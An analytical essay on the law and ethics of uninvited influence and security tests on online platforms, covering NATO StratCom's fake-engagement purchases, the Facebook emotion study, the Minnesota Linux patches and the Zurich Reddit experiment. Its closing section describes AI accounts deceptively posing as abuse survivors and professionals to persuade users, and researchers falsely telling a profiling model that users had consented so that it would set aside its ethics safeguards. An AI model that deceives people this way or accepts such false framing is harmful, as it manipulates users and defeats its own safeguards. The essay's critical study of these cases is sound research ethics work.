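There is a respectable argument that a forum has a security vulnerability if it can't tell fifty invented members from real ones. The American definition of good-faith security research doesn't mention code, and if a help-desk worker who gives out passwords is a vulnerability, the forum seems to be one too. Platforms themselves try to detect and remove fake accounts, as evidence from LinkedIn in the Sandvig case showed. The Justice Department also lists the integrity of stored information among the things the CFAA should protect. If a council stores 450 responses to a road consultation and fifty are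 from invented people, its records misrepresent public opinion about the road. The definition also covers the safety of people who use a service, and influence operations harm those people.

The opposing argument is that a flaw ordinarily lets someone do what a system's owner built it to prevent, such as read a stranger's receipt. A forum that lets strangers join and argue is working as its owner intended. Some of them will argue dishonestly, but no patch can fix that without changing who may speak, for instance by requiring anonymous users to prove their identity. The server also stores the false posts exactly as their authors sent them, so nobody has damaged the data in the technical sense. Barrett similarly reads the CFAA's terms for what victims can recover as covering technological harms like corrupted files.

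It is also unclear where the argument would stop. If a group is a vulnerable system because its members can be misled, then every group is one, and a swindler or a marketing firm could describe its ordinary work as testing. Portugal's lawmakers considered deception and specifically excluded social engineering, and the British proposal would fall far short of covering it.

The second argument is stronger for most of what an influence operation does, but not for all of it. Testing whether fifty automated registrations can get past a council's check for duplicates answers a security question, and an engineer could act on the result. But a researcher who measures whether residents change their minds about the road after reading the fifty responses is studying the residents. A study that does both has trouble meeting the "solely" requirement, because the researchers did not access the site only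 to test a flaw. It would also have trouble meeting the requirement to avoid any harm, at least if it told members sad stories about invented people.

A bot might sign up with a working email address, choose a password, log in and post, without using a stolen account or evading a block. Under Sandvig, and on the most natural reading of Van Buren, every gate was open, so the group running the bot has not accessed the forum without authorization. The group has broken the forum's terms, but the Justice Department won't charge it for that alone. The question of good faith doesn't arise, whichever argument about security flaws is right, because there is no federal hacking crime to excuse.

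The result under the CFAA is also the same for someone running the bot to rig the debate. A vaping company or a foreign government that used an ordinary account wouldn't have bypassed an access barrier either, though laws on fraud, impersonation or elections might apply. Congress wrote the CFAA to address breaking into computers, so researchers can't treat the lack of a violation as a sign that lawmakers approve of such research.

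The definition starts to matter when the group does something that needs an excuse. For example, a consultation might admit only residents who enter a code mailed to their home. Using a resident's code without permission looks like bypassing an authentication gate. A CAPTCHA is harder to classify. It doesn't check who has a right to enter, so it looks like one of Kerr's speed bumps. But under the Justice Department's policy, technology meant to keep people out can help prove that a defendant knew they were unwelcome.

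The other example is the letter telling the group to stop. If the group carries on with new accounts, it will need the good-faith policy, and it will have to persuade prosecutors that a forum's trustfulness is a security flaw and that its deceptions were designed to harm nobody. The group would also struggle in the other countries if a court there decided that running the bot was unauthorized access. In Portugal, its defence would probably fail at once because the law excludes social engineering. In Belgium, it would have to show that it did no more than necessary, which could be hard because one fake account that survives for a day may be enough to prove that fake accounts can survive.

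In practice, a lawsuit is more likely than a prosecution. A forum can sue over its terms of service, and Reddit threatened the Zurich researchers with formal legal demands. But only the company can bring that contract claim. The member who spent an evening comforting an invented divorcee was not a party to the contract between the researchers and the forum, and the CFAA does not let people sue over a lost evening.

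## Scope: what a test may touch

A test's scope includes whom the researchers' accounts may talk to. Deciding this before the test starts is the best way for researchers to protect the member who comforted an invented divorcee.

### Proving a flaw with the least intrusion

In a commissioned test, the scope limits the targets, methods, duration and data. It also gives testers authority to carry out the listed activities without asking for permission each time, according to NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*. In an uninvited test, nobody has granted that authority, so the scope can only limit what testers do.

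CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, a model policy that the US cybersecurity agency wrote for other federal agencies, allows researchers to exploit a weakness only far enough to confirm that it exists. They may not copy data or leave themselves a way back in. Like IBM's rules for outside researchers, the template also specifies when to stop and report.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* advises researchers to test only on their own accounts or on accounts whose holders have given explicit permission. Department of Justice guidance for organisations that run disclosure programmes suggests letting researchers view only as much sensitive information as they need to identify a flaw, and forbidding them to keep it.

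The online shop's customer could easily have followed all of these norms by opening two accounts, buying a pencil with each, and trying to read the second account's receipt while logged in to the first. That would have proved the flaw without showing her anything about a stranger.

### Accounts, content and readers

An influence test needs the same limits, but they are harder to write down. A penetration tester can list the target machines by address. In the road consultation, the university group can list the accounts its agents may run and the people they may answer, but it can't list the people who will read the result.

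The methods mostly concern content, but the group also has to consider reach, the number of people who see it. A limit of fifty posts restricts how much the agents write, but one post could still reach the whole city if a councillor shares it.

Duration is also hard to limit. An attack on a server more or less ends when the testers disconnect, but a post stays up until somebody deletes it, and a reader may still believe it after that. Limits on data are simpler. If the group only wants to know how many false responses the council accepts, it has no reason to keep the names and opinions of residents who replied to them.

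When the group should stop depends on what it wants to find out. If the council accepts one false response, that is enough to show that it can. To estimate what share of false responses the council catches, the group needs a random sample of about 100 for an answer within ten percentage points, or about 400 for one within five. But to find out whether residents change their minds about the road, the group has to try to change the minds of actual residents.

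A test of a platform's defences often doesn't need real readers, but a test of people's beliefs does. The distinction is less clear on a forum where volunteers do most of the detecting, because testing that forum's defences means testing the volunteers.

### The NATO StratCom experiments

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Riga, has tested platforms' defences since 2019. Its researchers buy fake likes, comments, shares and views from companies that sell them openly, then measure how much the platforms remove.

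The researchers who test social media platforms by buying fake engagement have tried from the start to keep the public out of their tests. In the first round, reported in *Falling Behind* (Bay and Fredheim, 2019), they bought most of the engagement for fake profiles they had created. They also bought some for real posts by politicians, including three European commissioners, but chose old, neutral posts such as New Year's greetings and ordered comments like "Hello!" and "Thank you!" Their reasons were scientific as well as ethical. If users had noticed and reported the comments, the researchers could not have told what the platforms would have caught by themselves.

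*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which took place between September and November 2025. The researchers registered 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts made for the test. For some posts, they set up an automated process in which GPT-4o wrote the text, an image service drew the same invented character each time, and other software published the results without further human help. They then bought engagement from ten sellers and identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered it.

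The researchers checked the accounts five weeks after the purchase and the engagement after four:

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement removed |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% |

(For TikTok, the text and the table of the published report give different figures for the engagement that remained.)

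VKontakte, a Russian network, removed nearly all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. Someone who buys fake popularity may not care whether the accounts survive, so the right-hand column is probably the better measure of a platform's defences. The researchers also reported a sample of the accounts, and no platform removed more than a quarter of it.

On average the platforms removed 50.4 percent of the accounts, the best result since the tests began. This is an average of seven rates, so it doesn't mean that they removed half of the 30,011 accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) reported an average of only 15 percent for the 2024 round. Platforms may well have improved since then, but the test also grew. The 2024 round used 44 posts and tracked 6,632 fake accounts, and Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk thought it had probably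 escaped detection because it was so small. A test almost three times the size is easier to notice, which could explain part of the rise.

Limiting a test's scope can make its result harder to interpret. If a tiny test goes undetected, the defences may be weak, or the test may have been too small to trigger them. But the researchers could argue that a small test is realistic because a careful attacker would split a large campaign into small pieces.

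The 2025 round's 30,011 accounts were not necessarily excessive, even though a few hundred per platform can give a decent estimate. Sellers control accounts in batches, and a platform that recognises one account may remove the whole batch, so the accounts were far from a random sample. Adding sellers improves the estimate more than adding accounts does. The researchers also mostly hired fake accounts that already existed, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to how much harm the test did.

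### What the non-political limit leaves out

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describe the ban on political content as a key restriction. In the 2020 round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation 2020*, Bay, Dek and colleagues (2020) also rejected a test of whether purchased engagement can influence public conversations, which they considered unethical because it would interfere with genuine discussions. They watched their own fake accounts continuously to make sure no real person engaged with them, and capped spending at €300, partly to avoid supporting the sellers more than necessary.

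They also bought engagement on posts by two US senators, Chuck Grassley and Chris Murphy, who had agreed in advance which posts the researchers would use. According to Connecticut Public, the posts showed dogs and food. The researchers had prepared a way to alert any real users who interacted with these posts. They saw no sign that anyone had noticed the fake engagement.

The 2025 report has no section on ethics and describes no similar monitoring, although that round had a much larger potential audience. Besides the ordinary posts, the researchers ran advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube from fake accounts that they had bought. They spent €130 on the advertisements, which drew 206,234 views and 200 likes, and €121 on 17,442 fake comments underneath. (The report also gives a total of €252, but attaches it to the advertisements in one place and to the ordinary purchases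 in another. The two advertising sums add up to €251, so it probably belongs there.)

The researchers bought only the comments, because they expected views and likes "to come naturally". Presumably, then, many of the views came from ordinary people scrolling through their feeds. The report doesn't estimate how many people that was.

The non-political limit does some good here. An advertisement that says nothing about politics is unlikely to affect an election, and people see so many advertisements that one more from an invented person probably did them little harm. But the limit restricts only the topic, not how many people see the content or whether it deceives them. It also doesn't guarantee that the content is harmless, since a fake investment tip and a sad story about a divorce are both non-political.

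The researchers would have done better to follow the principle of least intrusion. Once a platform had approved an advertisement from a purchased fake account and begun to show it, they had proved that the platform could be misused in this way, and they could have paused the advertisement. They also wanted to know how many views a small budget buys, but they could have learned most of that by running an honest advertisement under the centre's own name. A platform might give a suspicious account less reach than an honest one, which is a reason to let the fake advertisement run for a while, but it's hard to see why the comparison needed 206,234 views.

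Hiring sellers also weakened the researchers' control over the test. On Instagram, the sellers delivered on average 340 percent of the comments the researchers had ordered for the advertisements. In a security test, a contractor who scanned more than three times the agreed number of machines would have to account for it. The researchers also had little control over how long the fake engagement stayed up. Thirty weeks after the 2019 experiment, Bay and Fredheim found that much of it was still online on the commissioners' posts. A researcher can't delete a stranger's comment on someone else's post, though she could remove it by deleting the post if it were her own.

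The researchers also paid the ten sellers about $230 in cryptocurrency. They labelled two of them as Russian, though the labels don't establish where a company really is. One of the two had received about $265,000 at a single address in a little over two years, so the test made no practical difference to its business. Still, accounts that delivered the test's non-political engagement had also promoted pro-Kremlin posts on VKontakte and praise for China's military on several other platforms. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues themselves recommend sanctions on companies that sell manipulation.

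The payments let Latvia's financial intelligence unit study how the sellers move money, and it could reliably trace four of the ten. That seems worth $230, but anyone who pays the people they are investigating should first set a limit and write it into the scope, as the centre did in 2020.

### What harmless tests may miss

Platforms have a reasonable objection to harmless tests. *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies often say they prioritize content that is likely to cause harm or have a large effect. The researchers designed their tests to do neither. A platform could therefore ignore a thousand fake likes on a dull post and still respond quickly to an attack on an election.

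Fredheim and colleagues reply that cheap fake accounts leave a very recognisable trail, so a platform that misses them is unlikely to catch a more determined attacker automatically. They add that a seller with commercial clients may later take on political ones, and the centre's own observations of the accounts support this.

Other evidence partly supports the objection. Odessa Journal's *Russian influence operation “Matryoshka” is losing impact on social media* reports findings by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, about a Kremlin-backed campaign that imitates well-known news outlets. In the second quarter of 2025, X removed 73 percent of the posts the institute detected, and TikTok and Bluesky each removed over 90 percent. In the centre's test a few months later, TikTok removed 4 percent of the fake accounts and Bluesky removed none of the fake engagement.

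These figures measure different things. The institute counted posts that its analysts found, which may also be easier for platforms to find. But the gap is too wide to use the centre's removal rates to predict what would happen to a political campaign.

### One word on eight platforms

*Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), a University of Notre Dame study, had a much narrower scope. It tested whether platforms enforce their rules on bots and AI-generated content. The researchers created accounts by hand on X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn. A script then logged in through a browser, as a person would, and published content made with OpenAI's models of the time. Those models are now out of date, but the design is still a good example of restraint.

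On most of the platforms, the whole post was the word "test". On Instagram it was a picture of that word, and on TikTok it was a video of an AI-generated image of the Cliffs of Moher with "test" as the caption. The group put the Reddit post in a private forum it had created for the purpose. The bots did not like, share or reply to anything. The group consulted its university's ethics board, which considered the posts benign enough. The group then checked the posts every two weeks until the end of July.

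Facebook and Instagram each suspended three of Radivojevic and colleagues' accounts before a fourth got through. No platform acted against any of the final posts. The group's conclusion that all eight platforms failed to detect and prevent the bots is too strong, because Facebook and Instagram detected several. Reddit, as the group acknowledges, had no bot rule for the post to break. A Mastodon moderator who saw the word "test" had no particular reason to suspect a machine.

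The group acknowledges most of these limits. A model that writes one prescribed word leaves no trace of its style, so the study couldn't show whether platforms recognise AI-written text. Nor could it show whether a bot becomes easier to detect once it talks to people. The study did show that an ordinary browser script could log in and post on all eight sites.

### From no audience to persuasion

These designs differ mainly in how much they involve other people. At one end, testers have no audience. They can create accounts and use them only to view content. *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025) used this method to see what TikTok, Instagram and YouTube show to new users. Testers can also study fake accounts made by others. Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, found 735 TikTok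 accounts impersonating parties or candidates around five elections in 2024 and 2025. It reported them, and TikTok removed 78.9 percent.

Researchers gathered this evidence about political content without publishing any such content themselves. It can show how a platform treats the accounts they find, but not how many fake accounts go undetected.

The Notre Dame test went a little further, because strangers could see most of its posts, though the posts contained nothing for them to believe. A test like this can show whether a bot can get onto a platform, but not whether it could stay there through a month of arguing with other users.

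NATO StratCom's ordinary purchases produced far more fake activity, though again with no intended audience. The great advantage of buying engagement is that the researchers know it is fake and can calculate what share a platform misses. But a removal rate doesn't show whether the remaining likes and comments would have fooled anyone.

After running tests with no intended audience, the centre ran advertisements, which needed viewers. These showed that a fake account can buy a lot of reach for very little money. The advertisements got about one like for every thousand views, and even a like is weak evidence of belief.

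The road consultation doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because a test can change a decision without persuading anyone. Perhaps only a clerk would read fifty false responses that just tick boxes, but they could still reverse the result.

In the tests that go furthest, the accounts try to change what people think or do, as the Zurich researchers' accounts did on Reddit. Protothema's *NATO researchers used social media to learn details of a military exercise* (2019) describes another such test, lasting about a month, in which NATO StratCom researchers used fake accounts during an allied exercise to identify troops, locate battalions and manipulate soldiers into "undesirable behavior".

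Unlike a removal rate, a test of this sort can show whether people act on a deception in their ordinary surroundings. It is weaker evidence about people outside the test, since soldiers on exercise may respond quite differently from residents arguing about a road. The principle of least intrusion is also little help to these researchers. A security tester can prove a flaw and stop before doing any damage, but these researchers can't prove that a deception persuades people until it has persuaded someone.

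## Consent: the people exposed to a test

If a test depends on deceiving people, their consent matters regardless of what the owner has agreed to. One Facebook experiment is a useful case because Facebook ran it, so the owner's permission was never in doubt.

### The Facebook experiment

In June 2014 the journal *PNAS* published a study of 689,003 Facebook users by Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who worked on it while at Cornell University. They wanted to know whether moods can spread online between people who have no direct contact.

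Facebook's News Feed already chose which posts people saw from their friends. For a week in January 2012, the researchers had it withhold some emotional posts as well, choosing from those with at least one positive word for some users and those with at least one negative word for others. Each time a user loaded the feed, each of these posts had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being withheld, depending on the user. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages. For comparison groups, the feed withheld a similar share of posts at random.

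The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words and 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the 0.2 that psychologists usually call small. Because these are averages, they can't rule out a larger effect on a few people, such as those who were already depressed.

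The argument that followed was mostly about consent. The paper said that software had counted the words, so no researcher read anyone's posts, and that this was consistent with the Data Use Policy that every user accepts, "constituting informed consent for this research". A month later, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. He did not withdraw the paper. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on human research. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes.

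In Facebook's favour, the feed was never a neutral record of what people's friends had posted, and the company constantly adjusted it. But a data policy mainly covers privacy, and this experiment also changed what people saw. Sen and colleagues deny that using a platform amounts to agreeing to take part in research, but they still treat its terms as a baseline agreement on how researchers may use people's data. The terms seem unable to do more than that. Users accepted the policy before they opened their accounts, so they can hardly have learned from it what would happen in one week of January 2012, or how to avoid it.

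Because Facebook, the platform's owner, ran the study, the university's ethics board never had to ask whether the users had agreed.

### From Belmont to Menlo

The federal rules that did not bind Facebook rest on the *Belmont Report*, which the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1979) published as guidance for medical and behavioural research. Its first principle, respect for persons, requires researchers to treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, which in practice means getting their informed consent, and to protect those who aren't capable. Its second, beneficence, requires researchers to weigh a study's risks against its benefits. The third, justice, requires them to choose subjects fairly, so that the burden doesn't simply fall on whoever is easiest to reach.

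*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, applied these principles to computer security research. Security researchers had often overlooked the principles because they saw themselves as studying machines. *The Menlo Report* therefore focuses on whether the work could harm people, including those who are not its subjects. For example, researchers who experiment with a network of hijacked home computers may never learn who owns the computers, but a mistake could still crash them.

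The Menlo Report adds a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest. Researchers should find out which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. This matters most when they can't identify everyone they might affect, since people who don't know about a study can't complain about it.

The broader question about harm makes a difference on a forum. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the US health department's regulations, defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with them or from identifiable private records. A member who argues with an AI account probably qualifies. If another member reads the exchange and believes a false claim in it without responding, the researchers have learned nothing about her, so she is probably not a subject under this definition, although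 she still counts under *The Menlo Report*.

*The Menlo Report* also contains the best argument for relying on the owner's consent. It suggests that platform companies may be able to consent for their customers when researchers can't practicably ask each one. But it presents this as a possibility for minimal-risk research, and it tells researchers to consider whether the company has valid authorization from its users. The idea comes from the rule that a parent may consent for a child, or a relative for an unconscious patient. Unlike those children and patients, most forum members can decide for themselves, and the platform company is not their guardian.

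### Doing without consent

American ethics boards can waive consent only if a study meets all the required conditions. *The Menlo Report* lists four: minimal risk, no adverse effect on people's rights and welfare, no practicable way to do the research without the waiver, and further information afterwards where appropriate. The current rules add a fifth, that researchers using identifiable private information must need it in identifiable form.

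The rules apply only to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, so many influence tests fall outside them. They are still a good way to examine such a test. Suppose one of the university group's fifty accounts poses as a local parent and argues about the road with a stranger on a residents' forum.

*Minimal risk* means that the harm or discomfort researchers expect is no more likely, and no worse, than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. A civil disagreement about traffic would probably qualify, since people argue with strangers online every day and some of those strangers lie, but the invented divorce probably wouldn't. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, a Horizons interview about the Zurich experiment, that an AI posing as a trauma therapist would probably have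 taken the study out of the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in their everyday lives.

Hurst adds that if she had sat on the ethics committee, she might not have foreseen that the AI would do this. A committee can read the script a human actor will use to deceive people in a study, but an agent writes its lines as it goes. The committee would therefore have to approve limits on what the agent may invent, and someone would have to check that it keeps to them.

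Boards that took the definition's comparison with daily life literally would also, oddly, give researchers the most freedom on the forums whose members have already been treated worst by others. If a forum is already full of fake accounts, one more adds little to its members' ordinary risk.

*Rights and welfare* must refer to interests other than the right to refuse, such as privacy, money or a say in public decisions. Every waiver removes the right to refuse, so if that counted, no study would ever pass. If the stranger and the account only exchange opinions, she has probably lost nothing of this kind. But if the account persuades her to withdraw her objection to the road, and the council votes before she learns the truth, she has lost her say in that decision, and a later explanation can't restore it.

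The third condition, *impracticability*, may not be met, even though telling her that the account is artificial would ruin the test. The group could ask for volunteers who agree that researchers may mislead them at some point in the next three months. The regulations recognise this kind of agreement. They exempt some brief and harmless experiments from most of their requirements, but exempt those involving deception only if the participants agreed in advance to be misled. Volunteers might be warier than other residents, and the group would learn less about people who never volunteer. A board would have to decide whether these problems make the research impracticable or only weaken it.

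*Information afterwards* is required "whenever appropriate", which gives the board wide discretion. This is also the hardest condition to satisfy on an anonymous forum.

### The defence of deception

Researchers deceive people because people who know about a test behave differently. If the group announced that some accounts on the forum were artificial, members would check each other's histories and doubt anyone who joined last month. The group would then be measuring how well members spot fakes after a warning. Real influence operations give no warning, so the forum might seem much safer than it is.

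This is a good argument, but it only justifies hiding the fact that would change people's behaviour, and only until the researchers have observed that behaviour. It doesn't justify using a sad story if an unemotional opinion about bus lanes would answer the same research question. Sen and colleagues ask researchers who use deception to limit the scope, frequency and "emotional weight" of what they expose people to, and to show an oversight board that no less harmful method would work.

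Honeypots are a well-established form of deception in security research. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a deliberately exposed server, that lures attackers so that researchers can watch them. Researchers don't ask the attackers for consent, because asking would reveal the decoy. Sen and colleagues point out that researchers may still have duties to the attackers, such as not exposing their identities. But a honeypot is much easier to defend than a fake neighbour on a forum, because the attacker has chosen to break into something, while the forum member has only assumed that a person who claims to live on her street is telling the truth.

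### What debriefing can repair

Debriefing corrects the false impression that the researchers created. It also gives people back some control if they can have their data deleted. *The Menlo Report* notes that ethics boards may require debriefing partly to limit the loss of trust in researchers. But debriefing can't give back the time someone spent comforting an invented person, or undo what people did before they were told, such as changing their response to a consultation or quarrelling with a real neighbour who took the other side.

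Debriefing can itself do harm. *The Menlo Report* considers a study of phishing, in which researchers send fake scam emails without consent. They might ask a board to let them skip the debriefing, arguing that people would suffer more from learning that researchers had fooled them than from an actual scam. The board would then weigh this against the value of the findings. The argument may sometimes be right, but boards should be wary of it, because it gives researchers a stronger case for not telling people about a deception the more humiliating that deception is.

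People exposed to a test can be hard to find afterwards. The group can probably message a member who replied to one of the fifty accounts, because it has her username, but it doesn't know who else read the thread. It can label the posts as fake or ask the moderators to pin a notice, but only people who come back will see it. NATO StratCom would have had the same problem with the people who saw its advertisements, because advertisers don't normally learn who their viewers were.

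A platform's owner often knows who was exposed to a test. Facebook assigned users to its experiment by their account numbers, so it could in principle have written to them all. A forum company may have logs of who opened a thread. The owner's cooperation can therefore be more useful for debriefing users than for consenting on their behalf. Testers who act without the owner's permission can still ask for help afterwards, but the company will have only just learned about the test and may be less willing to help.

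### Borrowing the rules of vaccine trials

In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect healthy people, for example to see whether a vaccine protects them. Medical ethics allows this under strict conditions, and Sen and colleagues propose adapting those conditions to social challenge studies such as the Zurich experiment. Researchers would need a strong scientific reason, relevant expertise and, where possible, independent review. They would obtain consent or justify going without it, use the lowest exposure that could answer their question, and check later for lasting harm to the people exposed.

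Two further conditions are especially hard for influence tests to meet. The first is that no alternative exists. In medicine, this means that no animal study, laboratory work or simulation could give the same result. Sen and colleagues concede that social researchers can rarely claim this, because they can nearly always use a simulation, an archive or observation instead. They therefore ask whether the alternatives would provide knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism, and they want researchers to document why they rejected each one. A survey experiment, for instance, can show whether a false claim shifts people's beliefs, but not how friends and a platform's algorithm would spread it.

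As worded, the condition is too easy to meet. No alternative is as realistic as a live test, so researchers who insist on equal realism will always find the alternatives inadequate. A stricter version would allow a live test only if the extra realism could change what somebody does. If the council would tighten its checks after a convincing trial with paid volunteers on a copy of its website, a live test would add little.

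The other condition concerns third parties. Doctors can isolate infected volunteers until they are no longer contagious, but a resident who reads an invented accident statistic on the forum may repeat it to people who have never heard of the forum. Sen and colleagues want researchers to design studies so that this is unlikely, watch for effects on the wider community, and debrief third parties too. It is hard to see how the group could debrief them, since the resident may not remember where she read the statistic and could keep passing it on indefinitely.

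The analogy is also weak on dose. A clinic can measure out a small amount of a virus. Sen and colleagues want researchers to quantify how often, how intensely and for how long people see harmful content, but they leave the relation between dose and harm to future work.

*Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?* (Clifford and Sullivan, 2023) measured the effect of a small exposure using a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. It found that asking people about a conspiracy theory in the standard way made them more likely to endorse it a week later. Sen and colleagues report the increase as 3 percent across 18 questions, but do not specify whether they mean percentage points. If 200 of 1,000 people believed a theory at the start, an increase of 3 percentage points would add 30 believers, while a relative increase of 3 percent would add 6. The increase did not occur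 when the question offered an ordinary explanation of the same event as an alternative.

An agent that argues for weeks could plausibly do more damage than a survey question, which doesn't argue for anything, though a change after one week may not last. Survey researchers can remedy the problem by printing a second option, and they lose little by doing so. That remedy doesn't suit an influence test, because an account that fairly presents both sides is no longer imitating an influence operation. The group could offer the other side only in the debriefing, to those it managed to reach.

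The largest difference between a challenge trial and an uninvited test is that the trial's volunteers know they are in one. They hear the risks, ask questions and can leave, and much of the case for letting doctors infect them depends on that. Doctors also examine volunteers first and turn away anyone whom the infection might seriously hurt. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out what a "healthy" participant would be online, and testers can't screen people they haven't invited anyway. The test may even draw in the people it is most likely to hurt. If an account tells a story about a painful divorce, the members most likely to answer are those who have been through one.

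## Community rules: the Linux kernel and Reddit experiments

Researchers can't ask every reader of a forum for consent, but many forums already have rules against fake members. Volunteers usually write and enforce those rules. Because these volunteers don't own the servers and members seldom elect them, researchers may decide they don't need the volunteers' permission. A University of Minnesota team didn't get permission before testing the Linux kernel's maintainers in 2020, and neither did the Zurich team before its Reddit experiment in 2024.

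### The Linux patches

The Linux kernel has no single owner, because contributors or their employers generally keep the copyright in the code they write. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, to the maintainer in charge of that part of the kernel. The maintainer reviews it and either rejects it or passes it on towards Linus Torvalds, the project's founder. Accepted patches eventually run on phones and bank servers, so it is worth knowing whether a stranger could slip in a security hole.

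Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to find out. They had noticed places in the kernel where only one condition was missing for a vulnerability. In August 2020 they sent maintainers a handful of patches under invented names. Each flawed patch appeared to fix a minor bug but also supplied the missing condition, for example by letting the kernel keep using memory it had already freed. Wu and Lu called these patches "hypocrite commits".

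The researchers did take precautions. By their account, each patch changed fewer than five lines, to save reviewers' time. If a maintainer approved one by email, the researchers pointed out the flaw at once and supplied a correct fix, so the bad code never entered the kernel. This scope limited technical damage quite well.

As Sen and colleagues recount, however, Wu and Lu neither told the maintainers nor obtained proper approval first. They thought of the study as research on a process and went to their university's ethics board only after the experiment. The board then decided that the study was not human research. The federal definition of a human subject can be read that way, but the maintainers could reasonably find the decision absurd, since they read the patches and the experiment depended on their making a mistake.

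In April 2021, maintainers found that patches from another student in Lu's group were worthless. The student said that a new code-analysis tool had produced them, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, suspected a second experiment. He announced that he would reject future contributions from the university, and he prepared to remove 190 that maintainers had already accepted. The university suspended the research. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. In their open letter, they said they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the patches.

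The kernel's developers had to do most of the cleanup. The Technical Advisory Board reported in May 2021 that they had re-examined 435 contributions from the university. They judged 349 correct and found 39 that still needed repair, and later changes had already fixed or superseded most of the others. The faults seem to have been ordinary mistakes by people trying to help. The board also found that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch in the experiment itself.

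A few five-line patches therefore led to the review of hundreds that had been submitted in good faith. Wu and Lu had limited how much code they touched, but the amount of work they caused depended on how many of the university's contributions the maintainers had been taking on trust. The ban also penalized students and staff who had nothing to do with the experiment.

### The kernel's rules for researchers

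The kernel project later added guidelines for researchers to its documentation. Anyone may study the public mailing lists and code without asking permission, as long as they follow ordinary research ethics. Researchers doing active research on developers' behaviour must fully disclose it to the individual developers involved and get their explicit agreement.

Linux kernel developers invite strangers to send them patches, but under the kernel's guidelines they have agreed only to receive contributions made in good faith. This excludes deliberately flawed patches and misleading remarks in discussions. The project also discourages surveys, because they take up busy developers' time and give them little in return. Researchers who send a genuine fix should explain how they found the problem, which tools they used and how they tested the fix. The project recommends that first-time contributors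 have somebody check a patch privately before they post it.

These rules don't let a senior figure such as Torvalds agree on the maintainers' behalf. To repeat the Minnesota experiment with permission, researchers would need each maintainer who might receive a bad patch to agree beforehand. That may be less of an obstacle than Wu and Lu feared. A maintainer could agree in January to receive a few unmarked bad patches during the year. She might read a little more carefully for a week or two, but catching mistakes is already her job, and she would probably be back to her usual habits by June.

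### AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". The deltas are a public record of which arguments worked, which makes the forum attractive to persuasion researchers.

The Zurich researchers set out their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). From November 2024 to March 2025, they had AI models write replies to new posts, after filtering out posts that needed knowledge of events since 2023. They assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

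- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the community-aligned condition, a model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote in the forum's own style.

The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a judge model chose one through a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winning reply after a random delay, often about 15 minutes, presumably because posting a long reply immediately would have looked suspicious.

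Many of the accounts posed as people with particular identities or experiences. One described itself as a male survivor of statutory rape. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* also describes accounts posing as a surrogate mother who opposed a ban on paid surrogacy, and as doctors, lawyers and veterans.

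The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to instructions quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, reads this as a lie meant to get around the model's built-in safeguards. That is the most likely explanation, since the same sentence ended by telling the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

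The Decoder reported 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every 13 comments. The draft reports success rates of 9 to 18 percent, compared with 3 percent for human commenters, but it excludes more than half the posts because they had since been deleted.

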